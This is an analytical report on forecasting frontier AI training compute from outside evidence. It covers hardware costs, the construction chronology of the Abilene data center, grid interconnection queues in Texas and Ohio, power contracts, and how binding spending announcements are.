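Converting dollars to FLOP takes fewer steps for a developer that rents its chips. Denain and Wu assume $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour for H800s. At those prices and 35% utilization, $1 billion of rental buys between 4 × 10^26 and 8 × 10^26 FLOP, and the whole-site Abilene run would cost $3.3–6.6 billion. Owning should be cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that a typical large AI data center costs $8.5 million per megawatt per year, including the gradual replacement of the hardware. At that rate, Abilene would cost about $1.7 billion over 90 days. The annual cost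 of a one-gigawatt site would be $7 billion if its IT equipment lasted seven years and $13 billion if it lasted three.

### Why the exchange rate drifts

AI hardware has become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Records for single data centers imply that computing per watt grew at a similar rate, about 43% a year, because the record for power has doubled every 10 months and the record for computing every seven. The price of AI chips per watt has hardly changed, so computing per dollar should have improved at a similar pace.

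In 2026 a shortage of memory chips held back that improvement. Contract prices for server memory rose by 64% in the second half of 2025, and the market research firm TrendForce expected a further rise of about 270% in 2026 (*Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%*, 2026). Together, those increases would make server memory about six times as expensive as in mid-2025.

In April, Microsoft announced a $190 billion capex plan, 61% more than it spent in 2025. About $25 billion of that was for higher component prices, and without it the increase would have been 40%. Microsoft later cut the plan to account for lease accounting and late deliveries, but only the cut for late deliveries changed how much computing the company would have by the end of the year.

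TrendForce's own forecasts of capital spending show the same problem on a larger scale. Its *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) forecast that eight large cloud companies would spend more than $520 billion in 2026. By May, its *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) put the total at about $830 billion, with ByteDance added to the list. In October, TrendForce raised the 2026 forecast to more than $957 billion and its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%, which would bring 2027 spending above $1.5 trillion. The main reasons were higher expected prices for complete systems, component shortages, and suppliers who wanted payment in advance, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026).

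Ten percentage points of growth on $957 billion is about $96 billion. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that would appear to add 2.5 gigawatts of computing. But spending growth caused by higher prices adds no chips, and prepayments only move spending earlier.

TrendForce's estimate of the price effect is not credible. The firm expects memory to take 47% of nine cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. In early August it forecast about $1.3 trillion of spending for 2027, which would put memory at roughly $880 billion. Gartner (2026) expects worldwide memory revenue, including memory for phones and personal computers, to be just over $1 trillion that year. The nine companies are unlikely to account for that large a share.

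Server sales are a more direct measure of how much hardware the money bought. *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter*, from the research firm IDC (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026), reports that revenue from GPU servers rose 28% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while the number sold fell 11%. Their average price rose from about $118,600 to $170,200. Prices of servers without AI chips also rose by a third, and vendors mostly blamed memory and component shortages. For all of 2026, IDC's *Servers Market Insights* forecasts 54% more server revenue from only about 12% more servers.

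Fewer servers can still provide more AI computing, because a server sold in 2026 usually has better chips than one sold in 2025. An Epoch AI study of 500 AI supercomputers found that performance per chip improved 1.6-fold a year, according to ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*. If that pace continued and the number of chips per server stayed the same, 11% fewer GPU servers would provide about 43% more computing for 28% more money. TrendForce forecasts 31% growth in the number of AI servers, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). On the same assumptions, that would mean about 110% more computing, while in August TrendForce expected capital spending to grow by 98%.

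By these crude calculations, a dollar bought 6–11% more computing than a year earlier, far short of the usual 40%. Both calculations depend on the same assumption about chips, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A server count that includes only GPUs would also miss servers with other accelerators, including custom AI chips. Revenue from those servers more than tripled to $27.5 billion in the second quarter.

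Epoch AI's cost estimate does not reflect these swings because it applies the same $38 billion per gigawatt regardless of hardware or opening date. A 20% rise in server and network prices would add about $5 billion to that figure. Cheaper chips could lower costs. Microsoft says its Maia 200 delivers 30% better performance per dollar than the newest other hardware in its data centers.

### Which unit converts most reliably

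A count of chips of a known type is the best starting point, because an analyst only has to estimate how long the developer will use them, how efficiently, and how many it will use for one training run. Outsiders rarely have such a count. A count is much less useful without the type. For example, an analyst who assumed chips two years older than the actual ones would underestimate the computing by a factor of about 2.6.

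Installed IT power is the best available measure for most purposes. Outsiders can usually estimate it for a particular building within a factor of 1.4, and compute per megawatt rises at a fairly steady pace. A two-year-old conversion rate would give only about half the true compute, but a forecaster who knows the trend can correct for most of that error.

Dollars are the least reliable of the three. Converting them to compute requires an estimate of power anyway, and adds uncertainty about component prices, prepayments, leases and spending unrelated to AI. Some of these can change within a quarter. But companies publish spending plans before a site has any cooling equipment to photograph. A forecaster can use those plans to make a first estimate with a wide range, preferably after adjusting for price increases, and replace it with one based on megawatts as the sites are built.

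## How long before a model appears do the signs of its data center appear?

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at least partly at Abilene, where workers began clearing land 23 months before the release of GPT-5.5 and 27 months before that of GPT-6 Astra. At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, construction work began only about ten months before the release of Grok 3. Much of the difference arose because xAI moved into a disused factory, while Crusoe had to build Abilene on open ground.

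### The Abilene chronology

The table combines Epoch AI's dates for the construction with the announcements and model releases.

| Date | Event | Computing capacity in operation |
|---|---|---|
| May 31, 2024 | Land clearing starts for Buildings 1 and 2 | None |
| January 2025 | OpenAI and its partners announce Stargate | None |
| June 2025 | Oracle delivers the first racks of Nvidia GB200 chips | None |
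| July 22, 2025 | OpenAI says early training and inference are running | Part of Building 1 |
| September 26, 2025 | Building 1 is fully running | 127,000 H100e |
| December 24, 2025 | Building 2 is fully running | 255,000 H100e |
| April 23, 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 255,000 H100e |
| May 23, 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 are running | 509,000 H100e |
| September 3, 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra to a limited group | At least 509,000 H100e |
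| September 10, 2026 | Oracle says it has delivered six buildings | 764,000 H100e |
| November 1, 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 are running | 1,019,000 H100e |

Some of these dates are estimates. The third and fourth buildings looked finished in a March photograph, but Oracle wrote on April 22 that 200 megawatts were operating, which was only enough for the first two. Epoch AI therefore allowed another month for the next two to start operating.

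Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings. Epoch AI estimated Building 8's opening by comparing it with Building 3. Building 8 looked roughly the same in March as Building 3 had the previous September, when Epoch thought Building 3 was seven months from opening, so Epoch added seven months to the March date. It now puts Building 3's opening in late May, eight months after the September picture. The same reasoning would move Building 8's opening to late November.

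The long lead times at Abilene are also partly a product of hindsight. Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, less than six months before GPT-5.5, and worked out the 2024 dates from older images. Low-resolution satellite images are available about every three days, so an observer could have noticed the clearing within a week or two, but only if they already knew where to look. They also couldn't have told from a cleared field which developer would use the chips. The Stargate announcement, almost eight months after the clearing, gave outsiders a much better reason to watch the site.

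### Which training happened at Abilene

In *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene on GB200 systems. Nvidia describes a 100,000-GPU cluster that completed "multiple large-scale training runs" and calls GPT-5.5 the product of that infrastructure. Neither company mentions pre-training.

Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026), writing for the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis in *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, say that OpenAI used the cluster only for reinforcement learning, after pre-training was over, and that the training never reached 100,000 GPUs. They also describe GPT-5.5 as the first release from OpenAI's first scale-up in pre-training since GPT-4.5. On this account, OpenAI did a large new pre-training run elsewhere.

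The dates fit their account fairly well. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs needed the first two buildings, and the second was ready only four months before the release, which would have left little time for pre-training, post-training and safety testing. But OpenAI could have started a smaller pre-training run in Building 1 in the autumn, so the dates aren't conclusive.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later called Astra "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. GPT-5.5 must therefore have used 100,000 or fewer, which is compatible with both Nvidia's round number and SemiAnalysis's lower one.

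If SemiAnalysis is right, the 23-month lead applies only to the compute used for GPT-5.5's post-training. Forecasting the pre-training would have required watching another data center, probably an older one. A forecaster who assumed that all the training happened at Abilene could predict the release date correctly but still get the training compute wrong.

The link to Astra is stronger. OpenAI said Astra came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Texas site, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But when Stratechery asked whether Astra was a new pre-train, Brockman declined to discuss the model's internals.

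Buildings 1 and 2 together hold about 100,000 GPUs. The next two probably opened in late May, little more than three months before the September release, and that time had to cover both training and testing. Most of the run therefore probably took place in the first two buildings, perhaps with some early chips from the next pair. The last four buildings opened too late to have contributed much. Assuming that Astra trained on every chip on the site at its release would overestimate the size of the run by a factor of two or more.

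### What early reports got wrong

In March 2025 Bloomberg reported that Abilene would have 16,000 GB200s by the end of that summer and 64,000 by the end of 2026, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene*. Two months later the Financial Times reported that Oracle was buying about 400,000 for the site. In October, Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the number was more than 450,000.

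Part of the confusion comes from the term "GB200", which can refer to a pair of GPUs or a single one. If Bloomberg meant pairs, its figure of 64,000 would equal 128,000 GPUs, or about 320,000 H100e. If it meant single GPUs, the total would be half that. Both totals are far below the roughly 400,000 GPUs that Epoch AI's estimates imply for the finished site, so the ambiguity can't explain the whole error. Bloomberg's report may have described an early batch of chips rather than the full plan.

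SiliconANGLE's *Oracle reported to buy 400,000 Nvidia chips for first Stargate data center* (2025) made the opposite mistake by describing each of the 400,000 chips as two GPUs combined, which would make 800,000 GPUs. At Abilene's 2,060 watts per GPU, those would need 1.65 gigawatts of IT power, but the same article gives the whole site 1.2 gigawatts. The 400,000 chips must therefore be single GPUs, which would need almost exactly the estimated 824 megawatts of IT power.

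A forecaster could have avoided both errors with figures public by the summer of 2025. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) says that over 5 gigawatts of planned capacity would run over 2 million chips, or about 2.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, Abilene's 1.2 gigawatts would power 480,000 chips. This estimate is about a fifth too high, whereas the March report was too low by a factor of three or six, depending on what GB200 means.

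The same confusion recurred with Astra. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that OpenAI had trained it on "100K+" of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) correctly refers to GPUs in its headline but calls them server racks in the text. At 72 GPUs per rack, 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million GPUs, about 18 times as many as the whole site holds.

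Reports of the site's progress could be misleading too. More than half a year after the Stargate announcement, heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that there was still no significant progress and apparently no firm contracts for new buildings. That may have been true of the wider Stargate program, but chips were already running at Abilene, where construction had started almost eight months before the announcement.

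### From announcement to one gigawatt

The wait between an announcement and the first construction work has no typical length, and at Abilene work began before the announcement. Obando (2026) reports in *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* that the contractor Walbridge had only just broken ground in June 2026 at another Stargate campus, in Saline Township, Michigan. That was about 17 months after the announcement of the overall Stargate program. If the Michigan campus keeps to Abilene's pace, the first model OpenAI trains there will come out in mid-2028, about three and a half years after that announcement.

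Large sites can take even longer to fill. OpenAI announced its New Mexico site in September 2025, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the site will reach 5.1 million H100e in the fourth quarter of 2028. Its first buildings could be useful well before then.

In November 2025, Epoch AI found that the sites it tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt of facility power. The 1-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2, its second Memphis site, and xAI missed it.

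| Site | Construction starts | First capacity | 1 GW of facility power | Forecast for 1 GW, made in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | After 16 months | After about 29 months (November 2026) | July 2026 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | February 2024 | After 16 months | After about 25 months (March 2026) | January 2026 |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2025 | After 8 months | After 13–16 months (April–June 2026) | February 2026 |
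| Colossus 1 (xAI) | April 2024 | After 4 months | Too small | None |

The 1-gigawatt dates in the table are approximate because they come from multiplying Epoch AI's later estimates of IT power by a typical overhead. By these dates, all three large sites are two to four months behind forecasts made less than a year ahead. Meta's Prometheus site, which Epoch AI expected to reach 1 gigawatt in May 2026, looks even later. Epoch AI's recent ranking lists it at 676 megawatts of IT power, which would be about 970 megawatts of facility power even with an overhead as high as Abilene's.

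Press reports also gave completion dates that were too early. In March 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion* said the site's six remaining buildings were due by the middle of the year. Only two had opened by then.

xAI built Colossus 1 quickly because it put the chips in a former Electrolux factory. Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* gives the widely repeated figure of 122 days to install 100,000 GPUs, which is close to the 131 days that Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* counts from the first road on the site to 100,000 H100e. xAI trained Grok 3 there and released it on February 17, 2025, five and a half months after the site reached that capacity.

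Colossus 2 also started with an existing building. To power it quickly, xAI installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. A forecaster who expected construction to take 16 months, as at Abilene, would have predicted a date for its first chips that was about eight months too late.

The Memphis sites also show that a data center's user can change after the chips are running. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take all of Colossus 1, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor alongside xAI as users of Colossus 2. Anyone forecasting the next Grok from the construction would have had to subtract the part of the capacity that went to a competitor.

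New Carlisle, Indiana, is more like Abilene. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the first land clearing to February 2024 and the opening of seven buildings to June 2025. But DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that construction began in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running seven months later. Amazon's cloud division may not count land clearing as construction, but an outside observer should, because the bare ground was visible from space seven months before the reported start.

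The date a building starts operating is less certain. Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes it is 150 days after the roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior and to install and connect the racks. It assumes a longer delay if power or cooling equipment is missing. One building at New Carlisle needed more than seven months by Epoch AI's estimate, and Building 4 at Abilene needed about eight, so five months is closer to a minimum than an average.

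Later phases of a data center can take as long to build as earlier ones. Foundations for some of New Carlisle's next 14 buildings were visible in May 2026. The earlier buildings took 22 months to get from a similar stage to operation, so Epoch AI expects the new ones to open around March 2028.

### From working chips to a released model

Chips become useful soon after they arrive. At Abilene, OpenAI reported its first workloads about a month after the first racks arrived. Filling Building 1 with about 50,000 GPUs took about three months.

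The training run is harder to date because developers seldom announce when one begins or ends. Epoch AI studied 38 frontier language models and found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months are uneconomical, because chips and algorithms keep improving and a developer who started later with newer ones could finish a better model on the same date. On the current trend, frontier runs would reach that limit around May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

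Extending the same trend backward gives a training run of about seven months for a model released in September 2026. Building 2 opened a little over eight months before Astra, so a seven-month run on the first two buildings would have left about a month for testing. OpenAI hasn't said how long the run took, so this only shows that the dates are consistent with the trend. Developers can also add newly delivered chips during a run, so they can start training before the last building is ready.

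The delay between the end of training and release varies a lot. Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022, and OpenAI released it about seven months later, in March 2023. The delay for GPT-5.5 may have been only weeks. *GPT 6*, a running collection of news about OpenAI's models, quotes OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman as saying in March 2026 that he thought the model the company was training at Abilene would be the best in the world. The collection's compiler took this to mean GPT-6. If Altman meant GPT-5.5, which came out six weeks later, the delay was at most six weeks.

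These stages overlap, so adding up their longest durations would overstate the lead time. At Abilene, chips were running before the first building was finished, and models were released before the site was complete. The final table gives the lead time from each sign to each model. The entry for a finished roof assumes that Building 1 took five to eight months from roof to operation, and the Michigan figure is a projection. Most rows are based on one developer and two models, so the order of the signs is more reliable than the exact number of months.

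| Sign | Before GPT-5.5 | Before GPT-6 Astra | At other sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement before construction starts | – | – | About 3½ years (Stargate program to a first Michigan model) |
| Start of construction | 23 months | 27 months | 10 months (Colossus 1 to Grok 3) |
| Announcement after construction has started | 15 months | 19 months | – |
| Finished roof | 12–15 months | 16–19 months | – |
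| First chips delivered | 10 months | 15 months | – |
| First workloads reported | 9 months | 13 months | – |
| First building fully running | 7 months | 11 months | – |
| About 100,000 GPUs running | 4 months | 8 months | 5½ months (Colossus 1 to Grok 3) |
| Altman's remark about training | 6 weeks | 6 months | – |
| Buildings 3 and 4 running | 1 month after release | 3 months | – |

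## What do power contracts and grid requests add?

Developers usually request electricity before they build, so utilities often learn of a data center before it is visible in satellite images. Utilities also receive requests for far more data centers than will be built. By June 2026, large users had asked to connect about 474 gigawatts to the main Texas grid, about 90% of it for data centers, according to the grid's operator, ERCOT (2026). The record for total demand on that grid is 85.5 gigawatts. For the whole United States, *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) cites projections of roughly 50 gigawatts of AI data centers needing a grid connection by 2030.

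### From a request to live power

The rules differ between utilities, but a large data center generally goes through five steps.

1. Request. The developer tells the local utility where the site is, how much power it wants and when. In much of the country this has cost very little.
2. Study. Engineers simulate whether the existing lines and power plants can serve the site, and work out which upgrades it needs. The developer pays a fee or posts security. In Texas, most projects had to put up $50,000 per megawatt by July 24, 2026 to enter the current study, according to the law firm Butler Snow's *Recent Developments in Texas Data Center Interconnections*.
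3. Agreement. The developer signs a contract for the connection and the electricity. It may have to post more collateral and promise to pay for a minimum amount of power whether or not it uses it.
4. Substation. Contractors build the equipment that steps high-voltage power down for the site, along with any new lines. The developer often pays for much of this in advance, and some of the equipment takes 18 months or more to arrive.
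5. Energization. The grid operator or utility allows the site to start drawing power, which then rises in stages.

The Texas security payment is $50 million for a one-gigawatt site. That is enough to discourage someone with land but no customer, but it is less than 0.2% of the roughly $30 billion cost of the finished data center. A developer with a serious project in another state could afford to make the payment and later abandon the Texas site.

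The table ranks the main signs from weakest to strongest, although a very well-documented permit can be worth more than a vague contract.

| Sign | Can outsiders tie it to a data center site? | What the developer has at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Request in a grid queue | Rarely, since grid operators mostly publish totals | Little or nothing |
| Power purchase agreement | Often not | Years of payments, but for power it may use elsewhere |
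| Air permit for on-site gas turbines | Yes | Fees and engineering work |
| Signed connection agreement with a deposit | Sometimes | Collateral, minimum bills and exit fees |
| Turbine or transformer order | Only if the buyer names the site | Large payments, though the buyer may be able to move or resell the equipment |
| Approval to energize | Sometimes | Most of the cost of the first buildings |

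None of these signs shows whether a site will train models, and several don't even show that it will hold AI chips. Some evidence that would help is in private documents. For certain advanced projects, ERCOT (2026) requires a developer to attest that it has an end customer, a binding construction contract and orders for equipment with long delivery times. ERCOT may ask for the customer's contract or the purchase orders as proof.

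### The Texas queue

The Texas queue grew from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to about 226 gigawatts by November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. It had more than doubled again by the following June. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives a breakdown from ERCOT's report for April 2026.

| Stage in April 2026 | Gigawatts |
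|---|---|
| No study submitted to ERCOT | 321 |
| Under review | 93.7 |
| Requirements met, no approval to energize yet | 22 |
| Approved to energize, not yet operating | 3.2 |
| Operating | 5.9 |

Only 1.3% of the total was operating by April, but that figure doesn't show what share will eventually be built. The requests cover dates as late as 2033, and most were less than 18 months old, so little would have been operating by then even if every request were serious.

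One better reason to doubt the total is that adding up the queues can count the same data center several times. A developer who wants one site may ask several utilities for power and build wherever it gets an answer first, and each utility will record a request that looks genuine. ERCOT now makes developers disclose "substantially similar" requests. Its staff have also been reviewing the computer models that developers submit to show how a site will behave on the grid, and found only about 18% of the first 290 acceptable on first review.

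ERCOT used to study projects one at a time, until each new project began to invalidate the studies of those ahead of it. In June 2026, Texas regulators approved a joint study of all eligible projects, called Batch Zero, which ERCOT (2026) describes as the first of its kind in the country. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026) reports that, as of late July, the entry requirements had excluded 274 of roughly 498 gigawatts because the projects had no qualifying study, and another 20 because they had not supplied a computer model. About 205 gigawatts remained eligible, still 2.4 times the record demand.

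The Batch Zero study will allocate power to each project for every year from 2028 to 2032, so it is mostly evidence about models that will be trained at the end of the decade. Project developers are due to prove their financial commitment around June 2027, and a count made after that should be much more useful than any published so far.

A project can be delayed even after it clears the technical hurdles. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking connections, and ERCOT stopped approving large ones for energization. Seventeen large projects had completed every other step. They would reach full size over about five years and then draw 6.6 gigawatts, more than all the large loads operating in April combined. In September, ERCOT issued provisional decisions on which projects could enter Batch Zero, and its audit report is due on December 10. The trade publication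 Utility Dive reported that an ERCOT official told regulators the joint study would miss its April 2027 deadline.

Signed contracts in Texas also look high. The utility AEP Texas reported 41 gigawatts of contracted additions through 2030, of which about 36 gigawatts (88%) is for data centers and cryptocurrency mining. That single utility's share is nearly three-quarters of the national projection that Ghosh and colleagues cite. Either the projection is much too low or a good part of the contracted power will arrive late or never. AEP says the timing depends on whether enough generation is available.

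### What happened when Ohio asked for money

The case of AEP Ohio, a sister company of AEP Texas, is close to a natural experiment. The company stopped accepting new data centers in 2023 because it could not serve them all. By the summer of 2025, 50 customers had expressed interest in a total of 30 gigawatts (Tomich, 2026, *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*). That July, Ohio's regulator approved a special tariff (a set of prices and contract terms) for data centers above 25 megawatts.

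New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further* describes the terms. A customer signs up for 12 years, including a four-year period in which its minimum bill rises. After that period, it pays for at least 85% of the power it reserved, even if the building is empty. Unless its credit is very good, it also posts collateral equal to half of its minimum charges. If it leaves early, it owes three years of payments.

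AEP Ohio first asked the interested developers to pay for a study. Those who did wanted 13.0 gigawatts at 36 sites. It then showed them the contracts, and by February 2026 they had signed for 5.6 gigawatts. Each step removed about 57% of the remaining capacity, leaving 19% of the original total.

Ohio's manufacturers, who are challenging the tariff in court, dispute what the fall shows. Evans reports in *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* that they say the 30 gigawatts was a figure for the media that AEP never used as a planning forecast. If so, the tariff only confirmed what AEP's planners had already assumed. That is a fair objection to AEP's publicity, but the fall is still a warning against relying on request counts.

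A bigger problem is that the tariff made Ohio more expensive for developers as well as testing which of them were serious. The free-market Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) warns that the tariff could drive projects to other states. Some of the missing 24 gigawatts may be under development in Indiana or Texas. The 19% is an estimate of how much interest became contracts in Ohio under strict terms. The share that eventually becomes data centers somewhere could be higher, or it could be lower because some contracted projects may never be completed.

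The Ohio rate doesn't transfer well to Texas either. Applying it to the 474 gigawatts in the Texas queue would give 89 gigawatts of new demand, more than the Texas grid has ever supplied at once. The Texas queue is probably more speculative than Ohio's was, or much of it is meant for the 2030s.

Before the tariff, AEP Ohio had signed contracts for 12.2 gigawatts, which brings its total to 17.9 gigawatts. The company expects all of it to come online by 2035. The Buckeye Institute, also relying on signed agreements, puts data center demand in Ohio at no more than 3.7 gigawatts by 2030, up from about 0.6. Some of that gap may come from different data, but contracts also list a site's full size, which it may take years to reach. Even if no contracts were canceled, a forecaster who entered 17.9 gigawatts for 2030 could be too high by a factor of almost five.

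Utilities' requests feed into the forecasts of PJM, which runs the grid in Ohio and all or part of 12 other states. In January 2025 PJM expected peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with about 30 coming from data centers. In an earlier submission to PJM, AEP placed all the demand from customers without contracts in 2030, because a shortage of transmission lines was keeping them from signing. PJM's staff asked it to spread that demand over three years. AEP argued that the queue was so large that the forecast would hold even if some projects were never built. A large queue gives that protection if projects fail independently, but in Ohio most of them dropped out within a few months for the same reason.

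By September 2025, AEP (2025) counted Ohio projects only if they had paid for a study, although fewer than half of those megawatts later came under contract. Stricter counting is spreading. According to ERCOT (2026), a Texas rule that took effect in March 2026 will limit later forecasts to large users with signed connection agreements. In June, federal regulators ordered PJM and five other grid operators to justify or reform their rules for large users, according to Texas RE's *Large Computational Loads* (2026). Forecasts of data center demand may therefore fall in 2027 even if no one cancels a project.

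### Power purchase agreements and nuclear plants

In a power purchase agreement, a customer promises to buy a plant's output at an agreed price for many years, which helps the owner finance the plant. The electricity usually goes into the grid, where it mixes with power from other sources. A company can buy the output of a wind farm in one state to offset, on paper, the electricity a data center uses in another.

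Two nuclear deals illustrate the difference. In 2025, Meta agreed to buy 20 years of clean-energy attributes, the right to claim power as carbon-free, from the Clinton plant in Illinois. The plant was already running and continues to supply the local grid, so the deal gives a forecaster almost no evidence of where Meta will put its chips. Amazon, by contrast, bought a data center campus beside the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania in 2024, and anyone can watch its construction. Amazon later contracted for up to 1.9 gigawatts from the plant.

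The table gives the delivery dates that the companies set out in 2024 and 2025.

| Buyer and plant | Power | Planned delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Clinton (operating) | 1.1 gigawatts | June 2027 |
| Microsoft, Crane, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1 (restart) | 835 megawatts | 2028, later brought forward to 2027 |
| Google, Duane Arnold in Iowa (restart) | 615 megawatts | Early 2029 |
| Google, Kairos Power (new reactors) | 500 megawatts | First reactor by 2030, the rest by 2035 |
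| Amazon, X-energy (new reactors) | More than 5 gigawatts | By 2039 |

The two restarts together would supply about 1.45 gigawatts, a little more than Abilene needs. GPT-5.5 came out seven months after Abilene's first building was fully running. If Google opened a new site the day Duane Arnold restarted, and the site's first model also took seven months, that model would come out in the second half of 2029. On the same assumptions, the first models from sites powered by the new reactors would come out in the 2030s, when each megawatt will support far more computing than today's conversion assumes.

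The reactors' start dates are also only loosely connected to when any data center opens. Because the plants feed the grid, a company can open a site years before its reactor starts and run it on other power in the meantime. Nuclear agreements are good evidence that these companies expect to need a great deal of electricity for decades, but they help little in predicting the next two or three generations of models.

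### Generating power on the site

Developers who can't wait for the grid can build their own power plant. Ghosh and colleagues, one of whom works for the engineering firm Black & Veatch, set out a typical schedule. A developer can prepare the land, install gas turbines or engines with large batteries, and start running the first buildings in about 24 months. By about 36 months, it has installed and tested the main transformer and high-voltage equipment. The grid connection is ready 48 to 60 months from the start, and some of the gas plant remains as backup.

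On this schedule, on-site power lets the chips start two to three years earlier. The schedule is a proposal rather than a record of finished projects. Abilene and Colossus 2, which both started on gas power, beat it by a wide margin.

When a data center generates its own power, the air permit, gas pipelines and the turbines themselves are better evidence than grid records. A forecaster who took the grid connection date as the start of computing would be years late, and a site that never connects to the grid may not appear in the grid's queue at all. The air permit lists the number and size of the turbines, which, unlike diesel backup generators, the developer means to run every day.

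A manufacturer's total turbine orders are much less informative, because they include ordinary power stations. The 78 gigawatts of gas plants waiting to connect to the Texas grid in June 2026 have the same problem. Some will serve data centers, but the total doesn't show which plants those are. A transformer order tied to a known site is more useful. The main transformer in Ghosh and colleagues' design can handle at most 300 megawatts, so a campus the size of Abilene would need at least four like it.

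Adding on-site power to grid power can count the same computing twice. At Abilene, Crusoe sought permits for about 360 megawatts of gas turbines, and the site's planned grid connection was about 1.2 gigawatts. Together they total nearly 1.6 gigawatts, but the buildings need only 1.2. ERCOT's new rules make on-site and grid power even harder to separate. They let a site with its own generation reserve less transmission capacity, and let other sites connect early if they agree to cut their consumption when local lines are full.

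Permits can also come too late to serve as an early indicator. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, xAI ran gas turbines without an air permit, arguing that temporary turbines didn't need one. In the spring of 2025, aerial thermal images taken for an environmental law group showed more than 30 running. The county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines that July, more than four months after xAI released Grok 3.

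## How much of an announcement such as Stargate is binding?

On January 21, 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in American data centers (OpenAI, *Announcing The Stargate Project*, 2025). This statement of intent didn't oblige anyone to spend anything. By November 2026, nearly halfway through the four years, the flagship campus at Abilene was probably complete and had cost about $31 billion by Epoch AI's estimate, or 6% of the $500 billion. Other Stargate campuses are under construction, so the program has spent more than that, but outsiders can't tell how much more.

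OpenAI and its suppliers have since signed leases and contracts that are much more binding than the original announcement, though some would still be cheap to abandon.

### What it costs to back out

One way to judge a commitment is by what the company would lose by dropping it. The table starts with those that are cheapest to drop. The order is approximate, since a lease with an easy exit can be less binding than an option with a large deposit.

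| Commitment | Cost of withdrawing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Press statement | Some embarrassment | Stargate's $500 billion |
| Letter of intent | Usually little more, because the main terms aren't binding yet | OpenAI and Nvidia's plan for at least 10 gigawatts, September 2025 |
| Option | Any fee or deposit | Nvidia's right to support another 3.75 gigawatts in Ohio |
| Lease | Rent or an exit payment, often owed only once the building is ready | OpenAI's 8 gigawatts in Ohio |
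| Take-or-pay contract | The minimum payment, whether or not the buyer uses the capacity | Anthropic's minimum-spend deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| Financed construction | The money already spent, plus interest on the debt | The Stargate campus in Michigan |
| Installed chips | Most of the site's cost, minus what another user would pay for it | Abilene |

Expensive steps screen out developers who don't expect to finish. Suppose half of announced projects are serious. Every developer will issue a press release, so a project with a press release still has a 50% chance of being serious. If 90% of the serious developers and 20% of the others would pay a large deposit, a project with a deposit has an 82% chance. These percentages are invented, but AEP Ohio's tariff cut 30 gigawatts of interest to 5.6 gigawatts of contracts, which shows how strong the screening can be.

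Once a developer has paid for part of a site, finishing it can also make sense even if starting it would not have. At Epoch AI's rates, a one-gigawatt site costs $12 billion for the building, land and utility works and $26 billion for the equipment inside. If the finished site will be worth only $35 billion, the project would lose $3 billion, so nobody should start it. But a developer that has already spent the $12 billion should finish, because another $26 billion gets it a site worth $35 billion, unless someone offers more than $9 billion for the empty building.

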